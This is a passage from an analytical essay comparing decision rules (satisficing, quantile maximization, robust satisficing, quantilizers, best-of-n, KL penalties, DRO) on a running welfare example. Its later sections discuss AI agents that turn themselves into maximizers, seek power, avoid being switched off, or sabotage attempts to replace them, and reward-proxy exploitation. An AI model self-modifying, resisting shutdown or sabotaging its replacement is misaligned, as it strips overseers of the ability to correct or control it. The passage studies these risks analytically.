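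Maximizing the probability of success is therefore the same as maximizing expected utility for someone who cares only whether the outcome succeeds, as on Simon's two-level scale. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta made much the same observation in operations research in 1972. They noted that choosing the decision that leaves open the largest number of acceptable outcomes amounts to maximizing expected utility with utilities of 0 and 1 and equal probabilities.

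In the running example, the probabilities of reaching three thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold for average welfare | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any of the three |
| 6.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | B |
| 7.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The outcome depends on the threshold. At 5.5, the rule allows A, although every member of the minority gets 0. The rule requires B at thresholds between 6.4 and 7, and A from 7.2 up to 9.

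B wins at a threshold of 6.5 because its average is the same whatever the majority's share p turns out to be, not because it treats the minority well. If a larger survey ruled out p = 0.6, A would also be certain to reach 6.5, and the rule would allow it again even though the minority would still be at 0. A threshold on the average does not guarantee any particular person a minimum, so the section on minorities considers thresholds for each person.

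The step shape is a separate problem because it ignores the size of a shortfall. With a threshold of 7.1, a guaranteed average of 7 scores the same as a guaranteed average of 0. High thresholds also favor risky options. With a threshold of 8.5, A has a 25% chance of success, so it would lose to an option with a 30% chance of 10 and a 70% chance of 0. Some optimization methods replace the probability of success with a fragility measure, which accounts for how far an option falls short.

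### Choosing by quantile

Quantile maximization turns the probability rule around. The chooser fixes a probability τ and picks the option with the highest τ-quantile, defined by Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, as

Q_τ(W) = the smallest z for which P(W ≤ z) ≥ τ,

for τ above 0. At τ = 0.5, for example, the chooser compares medians. At τ = 0 the chooser looks only at each option's worst case, a rule known as maximin, and at τ = 1 only at its best case.

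| τ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 7.2 | A |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 | 7.6 | A |

B wins for every τ up to 0.25 and A wins for every τ above that. When W has finitely many possible values, the two rules are linked by

Q_τ(W) ≥ t exactly when P(W ≥ t) > 1 − τ.

A quantile maximizer thus fixes a level of confidence and chooses the option that meets the highest threshold with that confidence. The chooser doesn't have to define a good enough outcome, but does have to set the required confidence. Rostek treats τ as a measure of the chooser's tolerance for downside risk.

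Quantiles have two attractions when scores are doubtful. First, they don't respond to extreme values. If an error raised A's average at p = 0.9 from 9 to 900, A's expected welfare would jump to 230.5, but its median would stay at 8. Second, quantiles use only the order of the outcomes, so stretching the utility scale doesn't change the choice. The second attraction is weaker for collective preferences, because calculating average welfare already requires knowing how strongly people feel.

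Because the rule ignores extreme values, it can also miss a disastrous outcome. With τ = 0.3, A's quantile would be 8 even if its average at p = 0.6 were 0 instead of 6. Rostek advises against the rule where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

### The case for robust satisficing

Robust satisficing is meant for people who don't have the probabilities that the probability rule assumes. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) use a four-premise argument to defend it as a standard of rational choice.

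**Many decisions involve uncertainty that nobody can express in probabilities.** The economist Frank Knight distinguished this from ordinary risk. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Schwartz and colleagues think choosing a college is more like drawing from the second urn. Applicants have to guess how good each biology department is, how much they will care about biology later, and how attending the college will feel.

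This premise fits some unknowns about collective preferences better than others. A decent survey gives reasonable probabilities for the majority's share of a group. It is harder to assign probabilities to the strength of people's preferences, since pairwise comparisons may not reveal it.

**Under such uncertainty, maximizing expected utility is unreliable.** Schwartz and colleagues add that it may be self-deceptive, because the chooser has to invent the probabilities. But the philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, advises climate policymakers to settle on their best guesses and maximize anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad think the main worry about this advice is that the policy that is best under the best guess could be catastrophic under other guesses that the evidence doesn't exclude. That is a good reason to check the other guesses, but an expected-welfare maximizer who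 gave them some weight would also check them.

Robust satisficing is a reasonable alternative to maximizing. A robust satisficer decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest range of conditions. For example, a saver who wants $1 million at retirement would choose the investment strategy that reaches that amount in the widest range of circumstances, which may be quite different from the strategy with the highest expected return.

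**The alternative has a workable mathematical form.** This is info-gap decision theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, one of the three co-authors. The chooser starts from a point estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an option falls below the threshold. For an error in p, with a point estimate p̂, the robustness of an option is

the largest h such that W(p) ≥ t for every possible p within h of p̂.

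At p̂ = 0.8 and a threshold of 6.5, A passes as long as 10p ≥ 6.5, so p can be as low as 0.65 and A's robustness is 0.15. C passes as long as 4 + 4p ≥ 6.5, so p can be as low as 0.625.

| Threshold for average welfare | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Robustness of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.25 | Any error | 0.425 | B |
| 6.5 | 0.15 | Any error | 0.175 | B |
| 7.5 | 0.05 | Fails at the estimate | Fails at the estimate | A |

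This rule chooses B at 5.5, where the probability rule could not choose between the options, and A at 7.5. Maximin would still choose B at 7.5, because B has the best average in the worst of the three cases. Schwartz and colleagues stress this difference from worst-case rules, and add that in some situations nobody can say what the worst case is.

The method has many applications, including wildlife conservation, timber harvesting and monetary policy. These show that people can use the method, but not that they made better decisions with it.

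Schwartz and colleagues also distinguish their claim from Simon's. Simon recommended satisficing because people have limited ability to calculate, so an ideal reasoner wouldn't need it. Robust satisficing responds to missing information, which more computing power doesn't supply. If the argument succeeds, it applies as much to a very capable machine as to a high school senior.

### Whether probabilities come back in

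Mogensen and Thorstad examine the version of robust satisficing associated with Robust Decision Making, a planning method developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts simulate how several policies would perform in many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. In one study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did best when severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely.

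The difficulty is that an analyst cannot say a policy succeeds in "most" futures, or in the "widest range" of them, without deciding how much each future counts, and these weights behave like probabilities. Suppose a chooser in the running example counts cases instead of using probabilities. At a threshold of 6.5, A passes in two of the three cases. If the chooser splits the case p = 0.6 into p = 0.59 and p = 0.61, A passes in two of four, although nothing about the group has changed.

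Info-gap theory doesn't count anything, but it has a related problem when there are several unknowns. B's utility of 7 is also an estimate. With a threshold of 6.5, B is still good enough if that utility is off by up to 0.5 points, and A is still good enough if p is off by up to 0.15. To say which option is more robust, the chooser needs to know which of these errors is bigger. The chooser could compare them by dividing each by its likely size, but judging likely size requires probabilities.

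Some versions of robust satisficing look for options that do acceptably under many probability distributions, rather than in many futures. For these versions, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if the evidence is too thin for any single distribution to be the right one, weights on distributions are not probabilities of being right. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and say the objection is harder to escape when the possibilities are states of the world, since exactly one state is true. The possibilities in the running example are states of the world, because the majority has some definite share of the group, so a robust satisficer who is uncertain only about p probably does rely on hidden probabilities.

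They also ask why anyone who wants robustness should count the cases where an option is good enough rather than the cases where it is best. They treat each probability distribution as a voter. Counting the distributions on which an option is best resembles plurality voting, and counting those on which it is good enough resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. Under plurality voting the combination wins, but if the ballot has two slightly different versions of it and each gets 30%, the tax wins.

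Approval voting avoids this, since people who like one version will presumably approve of both. This matters in policy analysis because an analyst can divide one policy into as many versions as they like. It is a good argument against counting first places. But Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting methods, which need no threshold, might be better than both approval voting and counting first places. They reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing.

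### Dominated options

Satisficing can permit dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. If the running example also includes an option D that gives everyone 6.6, and the threshold is 6.5, then B and D are both certain to pass. The probability rule therefore ranks them equally, although B is better for everyone whatever p is. The 2020 working-paper version of *Tough enough?* gives a more realistic case, in which a planner could choose an acceptable climate policy over one that would cut emissions or costs further in every plausible future.

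Mogensen and Thorstad reply that passing the threshold can be necessary for a rational choice without being sufficient. The chooser can first keep the options that pass most robustly and then discard any that another option dominates. This seems right, and the satisficer gives up little by accepting it.

It does leave the problem of how to choose when no option dominates the others. At a threshold of 5.5, A, B and C all pass with certainty, so the choice depends entirely on the tie-breaker. A chooser who breaks the tie by expected welfare takes A, while one who breaks it by robustness to errors in p takes B. When the threshold is low, we can therefore predict very little about what someone will do from knowing that they are a satisficer.

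### Where a threshold on average welfare comes from

The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is more serious, because a small change in the threshold can switch the choice from B to A. Sometimes an outside requirement sets the threshold, as with the saver's $1 million or the load a bridge has to carry, but there is rarely such a requirement for average welfare.

Satisficing is also hard to apply to Bradley–Terry scores, because only the gaps between them matter, so an absolute threshold is meaningless. One solution is to measure from a reference option, such as the current policy, and require a new policy to be at least as good on average. If the current policy gives everyone 6.3, the threshold is 6.3, so B and C pass with certainty and A passes with probability 0.75.

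Robust Decision Making usually uses regret instead, which is the gap between an option and the best available option in the same future. An option is satisfactory if its regret is small. Lempert and his co-authors favor this because decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards. But whether an option is satisfactory then depends on which other options are available. Suppose the limit on regret is 0.9 points. If B and C are the only options, both stay within the limit at all three values of p. Adding A raises the best average to 8 at p = 0.8 and to 9 at p = 0.9. B now stays within the limit with probability only 0.25, and C with probability 0.75, although neither option has changed.

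Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold for this reason. They add that catastrophes are bad in absolute terms, since a planet unfit for life would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it. This argument is convincing for catastrophes, where people broadly agree on what to avoid, but it helps less in choosing between a threshold of 6.5 and one of 7.5 on a scale of ordinary welfare.

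The threshold is also easy to manipulate. Someone who favors A can look at the table and declare that 7.5 is the least the group deserves. Fixing the threshold before seeing the options prevents this, but every option might then pass, or none might. Another solution is to show the result at every threshold. In the running example, the most robust option is B for any threshold up to 7 and A for any higher threshold that its point estimate meets. This narrows the dispute to whether an average of 7 is good enough. Maximizers avoid this judgment, though they still have to decide how to compare one person's utility with another's.

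### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, raises a different problem, which concerns programs that can modify themselves. Imagine a program that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. In general,

E[U, if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists],

because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the program is still below its target, turning itself into a maximizer is one way to get there, and may be simpler than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that, without very good safeguards, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

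A reader of the post gave an example in which Sally's target is an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expectation would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can therefore meet her target by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

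Sally could also plan the whole game in advance and commit to refusing the 9. She would then have no need to change, but only because her plan is already the one a maximizer would follow. The argument also doesn't show that every satisficer will convert. One already above its target has no need to, although its rule allows it.

Another reader objected that Armstrong had left the satisfaction out of the utility function. If utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, Sally gains nothing from the tenth and has no motive to change. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It might keep counting its paperclips to become more certain that it had enough. The probability rule has this problem too, since an agent following it always prefers a 99.9% chance of success to a 99% chance.

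A similar thing can happen without rewriting code. A planner who needs a policy that scores at least 7.5 may ask a contractor to find one, and the contractor may search for the highest score available. The group then gets the option most exposed to the optimizer's curse, even though the planner was satisficing.

### Aiming for a range

In the discussion under Armstrong's post, the reader who objected also proposed a target with an upper limit. If the goal is an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11, a paperclip maximizer would overshoot it, so the satisficer has a reason not to become one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) develops a related idea into a working algorithm.

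Their agent tracks several quantities without necessarily trying to increase any of them. Its instruction is an aspiration set, a convex region of acceptable values for the expected totals of these quantities. For example, a shopper might aspire to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent also needs a model that gives the probability of each result of each action.

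At every step, the agent considers several possible actions and works out which expected totals it could still reach after each one. For each action, it shifts and shrinks its current aspiration set until the set fits within those totals. It then chooses among the actions at random, with probabilities that keep the average of the resulting sets inside the current aspiration set. For instance, if one action leads to a total of 4 and another to a total of 10, an agent with an aspiration of exactly 7 takes each with probability one half. After seeing the result, the agent chooses a reachable aspiration set for its new situation and repeats the procedure.

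Because every target along the way is reachable, Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up inside the aspiration set. The proof covers finite environments in which no situation recurs, and it assumes that the model is correct. Many actions are usually compatible with the same aspiration, so the agent can favor more conservative ones. A maximizer has this freedom only when options tie. But the safety criteria used to choose among the actions are heuristics, and the proof doesn't cover them.

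This answers Armstrong's objection fairly well where the upper limit is low enough to exclude what a maximizer would do, but it is less reassuring about how the agent treats a group. Suppose the aspiration in the running example is an expected average welfare between 7 and 7.5. The agent may choose A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, which gives exactly 7.5 but leaves the minority with 0 whenever it chooses A. If the aspiration also required an expected utility of at least 4 for a minority member, an agent mixing A and B could choose A with probability at most 3/7. Simon had already suggested that groups might use a separate pay-off for each person instead of a single total.

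An upper limit can also help when the score is an unreliable proxy. In the earlier example with one gross error per thousand, options scoring 4 were worth 2.0 on average and options scoring 8 only 0.1. A minimum score of 3 allows both, while a range from 3 to 5 excludes the options scoring 8. The chooser still has to know roughly where high scores stop being trustworthy, and can't learn that from the proxy.

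## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better options

A quantilizer relies on a base distribution of ordinarily safe options instead of an upper limit on the score. It ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in a 2016 workshop paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's announcement post, *New paper*, gives an example of a base distribution: the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

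The same post describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. The threshold is a rank rather than a level of welfare. With q = 0.1, an option is good enough if it beats 90% of what people would ordinarily do. Because the rule uses only the order of the scores, it also works with Bradley–Terry scores, which have no meaningful zero point.

### The guarantee

Write D(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution. The chooser goes down the ranking from the top, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. Each option inside this top fraction gets the probability

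Q(a) = D(a) / q.

An option that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, and options below the cutoff get none. At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q shrinks, the quantilizer turns into a maximizer over the options in the base distribution.

In the running example, suppose past choosers in similar situations took A 10% of the time, B 50% and C 40%. The point estimate ranks A first, C second and B third, so with q = 0.5 the top half is exactly A and C. The quantilizer picks A with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and C with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. It never picks B, the most common past choice.

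No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, it follows that

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = E_D[c] / q.

A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the base level when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The bound holds even if the chooser doesn't know that the harm exists.

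For a group, the cost function can measure any one member's loss. For example, a minority member's loss could be the amount by which their utility falls below 5, which is 5 points under A, 0 under B and 1 under C.

| Rule | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average welfare if p = 0.8 | Minority's expected shortfall below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the base distribution | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.18 | 0.9 |
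| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.36 | 1.8 |
| Point-estimate maximizer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The minority's expected shortfall doubles to 1.8 under the quantilizer, the maximum possible under the bound, because both options that hurt the minority become twice as likely. No other ranking of the options could make it worse, even if a lobby had corrupted all the scores.

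The chooser also didn't have to identify the minority or justify the threshold of 5. The same factor of 2 limits the expected shortfall of tenants, the elderly or any single person, at any threshold, because the proof covers every non-negative cost.

The quantilizer's bound applies to the expected result before the draw, and one time in five the draw lands on A and leaves the minority with 0. Always choosing B would spare the minority entirely but lower average welfare by 0.36 points. However, the chooser has to know how each option affects the minority to see that B is safe, while the bound holds without that information.

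### Why the chooser draws lots

Taylor also proved that, among all rules that keep every non-negative cost within 1/q times its base level, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score.

To see why, suppose a rule S gives some option a* a probability greater than D(a*)/q. If the cost is 1/D(a*) for a* and zero for every other option, its expected value is 1 under the base distribution and S(a*)/D(a*) under S, which is more than 1/q. A rule that respects the limit for every cost must therefore satisfy S(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option. The rule with the highest expected score under these caps is the quantilizer, which gives the best option as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

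Choosing at random among the better options guards against hidden harm better than always taking, say, the option at the 95th percentile, because a definite choice gives one option a probability of 1. If people take that option once in a million decisions, the chooser has made it a million times as likely, and that option could contain all the hidden harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the same point about algorithms that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy and similarity to human behavior. These algorithms tend to settle on a single action, and when the actions form a continuum, each one has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

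The factor 1/q assumes the worst about where the harm lies. A chooser who knows more about the proxy's errors can do better. Let e(a) be the gap between an option's score and its true value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_Q[ |e| ] ≤ √( E_D[(Q/D)²] · E_D[e²] ) ≤ √( E_D[e²] / q ).

If the root-mean-square error is 0.5 under the base distribution and q is 0.01, the average error among the selected options is at most 5. A chooser who knew only that the average absolute error was 0.5 would get a bound of 50.

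Better algorithms can't fully remove this growth. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how closely a method with an imperfect reward model can match a better policy. They measure that policy's distance from the base distribution by C, the average of its likelihood ratios. They show that every method falls short of the policy in some cases by at least ¼√(C · E_D[e²]), where E_D[e²] is the reward model's mean squared error. A policy that concentrates on the best 1% of the base distribution has C = 100, so the shortfall in those cases is at least 2.5 times the root-mean-square error.

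### Best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the base distribution D, is close to a quantilizer. An option a can win only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n · D(a). Best-of-n therefore makes no option more than n times as likely as it is under D, so its expected harm is at most n times the base level. Best-of-100 has the same upper bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

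Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities. If F(a) is the probability that a random draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then a wins with probability

F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

In the running example, best-of-2 picks B with probability 0.5² = 0.25, C with probability 0.9² − 0.5² = 0.56, and A with probability 0.19. Average welfare is 7.30 and the minority's expected shortfall is 1.51, both a little lower than for the quantilizer with the same cap of 2.

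Best-of-n has no sharp cutoff, and best-of-100 selects something outside the top 1% more than a third of the time. The quantilizer achieves a higher average score under the same cap, as the optimality theorem implies. It needn't take more computation either, because a chooser who knows the cutoff can draw from the base distribution until a draw passes it, which takes 1/q draws on average. This is a form of rejection sampling, which *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* also uses to analyze best-of-n.

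The version in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) clips any likelihood ratio above a chosen level M, so M corresponds to 1/q.

Developers who train chatbots by reinforcement learning more often use a KL penalty. The chatbot maximizes its expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution. Beirami and colleagues give the well-known solution, in which each option's probability is proportional to

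D(a) · exp(U(a)/β),

where U(a) is its score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that a randomized form of best-of-n approaches this distribution as n grows.

The exponential has no cap, so the size of an error matters. With β = 1 in the running example, A has probability 0.22. If an error raised A's score from 8 to 10, its probability would rise to 0.67 and the minority's expected shortfall to 3.5, nearly four times the base level. The quantilizer would still pick A with probability 0.2, because A already ranked first.

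A small KL divergence can also occur with an enormous likelihood ratio, which is how the penalty fails in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues analyze. Suppose the error in the score exceeds x with probability 1/x². An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million draws. A policy that raises the probability of such errors to one in 1,000 makes those options 100,000 times as likely. This adds about 20 points to the average score at a KL divergence of only 0.01, but improves nothing. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make those options at most 100 times as likely, which would contribute only 0.02 points to the average.

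Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this problem in Starling 7B, the reward model they searched most thoroughly. The best input they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of about 13, for a gain in reward of less than 0.03. They also note that a bounded score prevents the failure. The KL penalty is thus often adequate in practice, but unlike the quantilizer's bound, its safety depends on the tails of the error distribution.

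### Choosing q

The bound gets weaker as q falls, and it doesn't indicate how good the selected options are. In the earlier example, with one gross error per thousand scores, we can use the whole pool of options as the base distribution.

| q | Average score of selected options | Average true value | Share with a gross error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.24 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 1.83 | 4% |
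| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.69 | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 17.6 | 0.17 | nearly 100% |

Reducing the fraction from 0.1 to 0.01 helps, but reducing it to 0.0001 destroys almost all of the benefit. A chooser who watches only the scores will see every reduction as an improvement and be tempted to make another. Best-of-n has the same weakness, and Huang and colleagues prove that its results can get worse once n is too large.

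One defense is to fix q before seeing any scores. If the hidden harm averages k under the base distribution and the group will tolerate an expected harm of r, then q should be at least k/r. In the running example k is 0.9, so a group that would accept an expected minority shortfall of 1.5 needs a q of at least 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. At q = 0.6, the chooser picks A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3, and the expected shortfall is exactly 1.5. But this calculation requires estimating k, which for the minority means finding out who is in it.

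The best q can be quite sensitive to k. Suppose the estimated average welfare overlooks a hidden loss that averages k under the base distribution, so that the quantilizer guarantees at least E_Q[U] − k/q. In the running example, the best guarantee comes from q = 0.1 if k is below 0.08, in which case the quantilizer always takes A, and from q = 0.5 if k is between 0.08 and 0.18. If k is larger, q = 1 is best, which means sampling from the base distribution unchanged. The two thresholds are only a tenth of a point apart, and a planner is unlikely to know a hidden loss that precisely.

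*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a cutoff for a more specific problem. An agent can visit every state of its environment, rewards run from 0 to 1, and a fraction x of the states display false rewards. The agent picks a random state among those whose displayed reward is at or above the cutoff, and stays there. A cutoff of 1 − √x gives the best bound on its losses. If 1% of the states are corrupt, for example, the cutoff is 0.9. The agent does nearly as well as possible when x is small, but setting this cutoff requires knowing x.

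Hard tasks require a small q. If people find a good solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer will find one reliably only with q around one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a millionfold increase in any harm.

### When copying or maximizing does better

The guarantee assumes that costs are never negative. Carey considers the case where the proxy can also underestimate an option. True performance is the score U plus a hidden part I, and the chooser knows only that I averages at least −k under the base distribution. Carey calls demonstrations that meet this condition k-adequate. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should then get it right when demonstrating the task.

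| Hidden part of performance | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q |
| Never below −c, but with no upper limit | Maximizing or copying, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Copying the base distribution | E_D[U] − k |

When hidden losses can't exceed c, a maximizer already has a guaranteed minimum, and a quantilizer gives up score without getting a higher one. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, hidden benefits can mask hidden harms. Suppose B has a hidden benefit of 10 points and A a hidden harm of 50. Under the base distribution these cancel, since 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 × 50. The quantilizer drops B and doubles the probability of A, so it loses 10 points on average. If both hidden effects were 1,000 times larger, they would still cancel under the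 base distribution, but the quantilizer would lose 10,000 points on average.

MIRI's post mentions the same limitation, that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. How much this matters depends on the decision. It seems reasonable to assume that no option is enormously better than its score when choosing between chatbot answers, but not when choosing a constitutional reform.

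If hidden benefits have a known maximum c, the quantilizer still has a guarantee, but Carey's version of the theorem subtracts a further c(1 − q)/q. The guarantee can allow harm to a minority, such as low-income students using the college-admissions chatbot. Suppose human counselors mention the Pell Grant half the time, and the proxy ranks answers about it last. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never mentions it. The students' expected loss only doubles, as the bound allows, but they get no information about the grant.

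Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with faulty proxies. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was scored on how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of several hundred to several thousand human attempts.

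The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and pinball tasks, and substantially better only on the robot task, and only at q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The tests are weak evidence for or against quantilizers, because they were small and the trained programs only approximated true quantilizers. But they suggest that most of the safety came from imitating people rather than from the selection.

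### Costs that build up over repeated choices

A chooser who quantilizes many decisions separately can exceed the factor 1/q, but not for harms that add up across decisions. Suppose the group faces the choice between A, B and C every year, and the chooser uses q = 0.5 each time. The minority's total shortfall over the years at most doubles, because each year's shortfall at most doubles.

But suppose three years of A in a row would make minority families move away for good. The probability of this in any given three years is 0.1³ = 0.001 under the base distribution and 0.2³ = 0.008 under the quantilizer, eight times as high. When a harm depends on the whole sequence of T decisions, the multiplier can reach (1/q)ᵀ. Even with a mild q of 0.5, the multiplier can reach 1,024 over ten decisions.

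The chooser can restore the original bound by treating a whole sequence of decisions as one option and quantilizing over complete plans, but this selects less strongly for high scores. For two decisions whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with q = 1/8, quantilizing separately gives an average score of 0.94 per decision and a worst-case multiplier of 64. Quantilizing over pairs gives an average of 0.83 per decision and a multiplier of 8.

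There is a middle course if the hidden cost adds up over the situations that the chooser passes through. Let Z(s) be the share of time spent in situation s under the chooser's policy, and Z₀(s) the share under the base policy. The expected cost is then at most the largest ratio Z(s)/Z₀(s) times the base level, by the same argument as for a single decision. If η is the hidden cost under the base policy, the chooser can maximize

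expected reward − η · max over s of Z(s)/Z₀(s).

In a finite environment with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds such a policy in polynomial time, so finding one is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The example of the families who move away doesn't fit the assumption as it stands, because the harm depends on a run of years. It fits if the description of each situation records how many years in a row the group has had A. The chooser therefore has to know in advance which histories might matter.

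### When the base distribution is itself unjust

Past decisions make a poor base distribution if they wronged a minority. Suppose past choosers took A 60% of the time, C 30% and B 10%. The minority's expected shortfall under this distribution is 3.3. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer always takes A, which raises the shortfall to 5, and the bound of 6.6 rules out nothing. Carey's condition still holds, but only with a k so large that the guarantee is useless.

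The chooser could first remove the worst options from the base distribution, but identifying A as one of them requires knowing who the minority is and what it stands to lose. Dropping A from the original version leaves B with 5/9 and C with 4/9. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then picks C with probability 0.89 and B with probability 0.11, and the minority's expected shortfall is 0.89. The guarantee protects groups that nobody has identified only to the extent that the people behind the base distribution treated them decently.

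Errors in copying the base distribution matter too. If people take a harmful option once in a million decisions but a model trained to imitate them takes it once in a thousand, the quantilizer multiplies the larger probability. Such errors are a concern for options that are rare in the data, because the model has few examples from which to learn their frequency.

### Power-seeking and successors

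Picking from the top fraction does not by itself stop an agent from acquiring power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. For example, suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes if it keeps running and only one if its operators switch it off, and the base distribution gives all eleven the same probability. If the agent's goal ranks the outcomes in a random order, each outcome is equally likely by symmetry, whatever the value of q. The agent ends up switched off one time in eleven, as often as a maximizer would.

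This result comes from using a uniform distribution, which nobody has reason to think is safe. Suppose instead that the base distribution describes how human employees act, and that they sabotage attempts to replace them in one case in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then sabotage such attempts in at most one case in 10,000. That limit is meaningful for a single decision, but an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day would reach 10,000 fairly quickly.

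Armstrong's argument that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer has a similar answer. MIRI points out in its post that building a maximizer can be an excellent way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If people in the base distribution almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

A quantilizer's bound limits delegation to a maximizer only while such delegation is rare in the base distribution. A quantilizer has no reason to preserve its own design when it improves itself or builds another program. If its operators ask for a scheduling tool, it will write the kind that programmers usually write, which is one that maximizes a score. If that outcome has a base probability of 0.5 and q = 0.1, the upper bound on its probability is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is no constraint because a probability cannot exceed 1.

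## Distributionally robust optimization and its satisficing counterpart

A quantilizer limits how far the chooser can depart from ordinary behavior. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) assumes instead that the estimate may be off by a certain amount, and prepares for the worst error of that size. The chooser considers a set of distributions around the estimated one, finds each option's lowest average welfare across the set, and takes the option whose lowest average is highest:

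max over x of [ min over P in S of E_P[u(x)] ], where S = { P : d(P, P̂) ≤ ρ }.

Here x is an option, u(x) is the utility it gives a person, P̂ is the estimated distribution and d measures the distance between distributions. S is the ambiguity set, and its radius ρ sets how large an error the chooser guards against. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) gives the same definition with losses in place of utilities. At ρ = 0 the chooser is a point-estimate maximizer. If S contains every possible distribution, the rule becomes maximin.

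### What the radius measures

In the running example, the distribution describes who is in the group, and the estimate is 80% majority and 20% minority. Which distributions count as "near" the estimate depends on how distance is measured, and three measures are common.

- **Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals the share of the group that would have to be replaced to turn one into the other. For a group with majority share p, the distance from the estimate is |p − 0.8|.
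- **KL divergence** is the average of log(P/P̂) under P. It is infinite if P includes anyone the estimate rules out, so a KL ball contains only reweighted versions of the data.
- **Wasserstein distance** is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. If the two types of people are one unit apart, it is also |p − 0.8|.

Li and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance because a KL ball around a finite sample can never contain a continuous distribution.

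With total variation, the worst case for A and C is the lowest majority share in the set, p = 0.8 − ρ.

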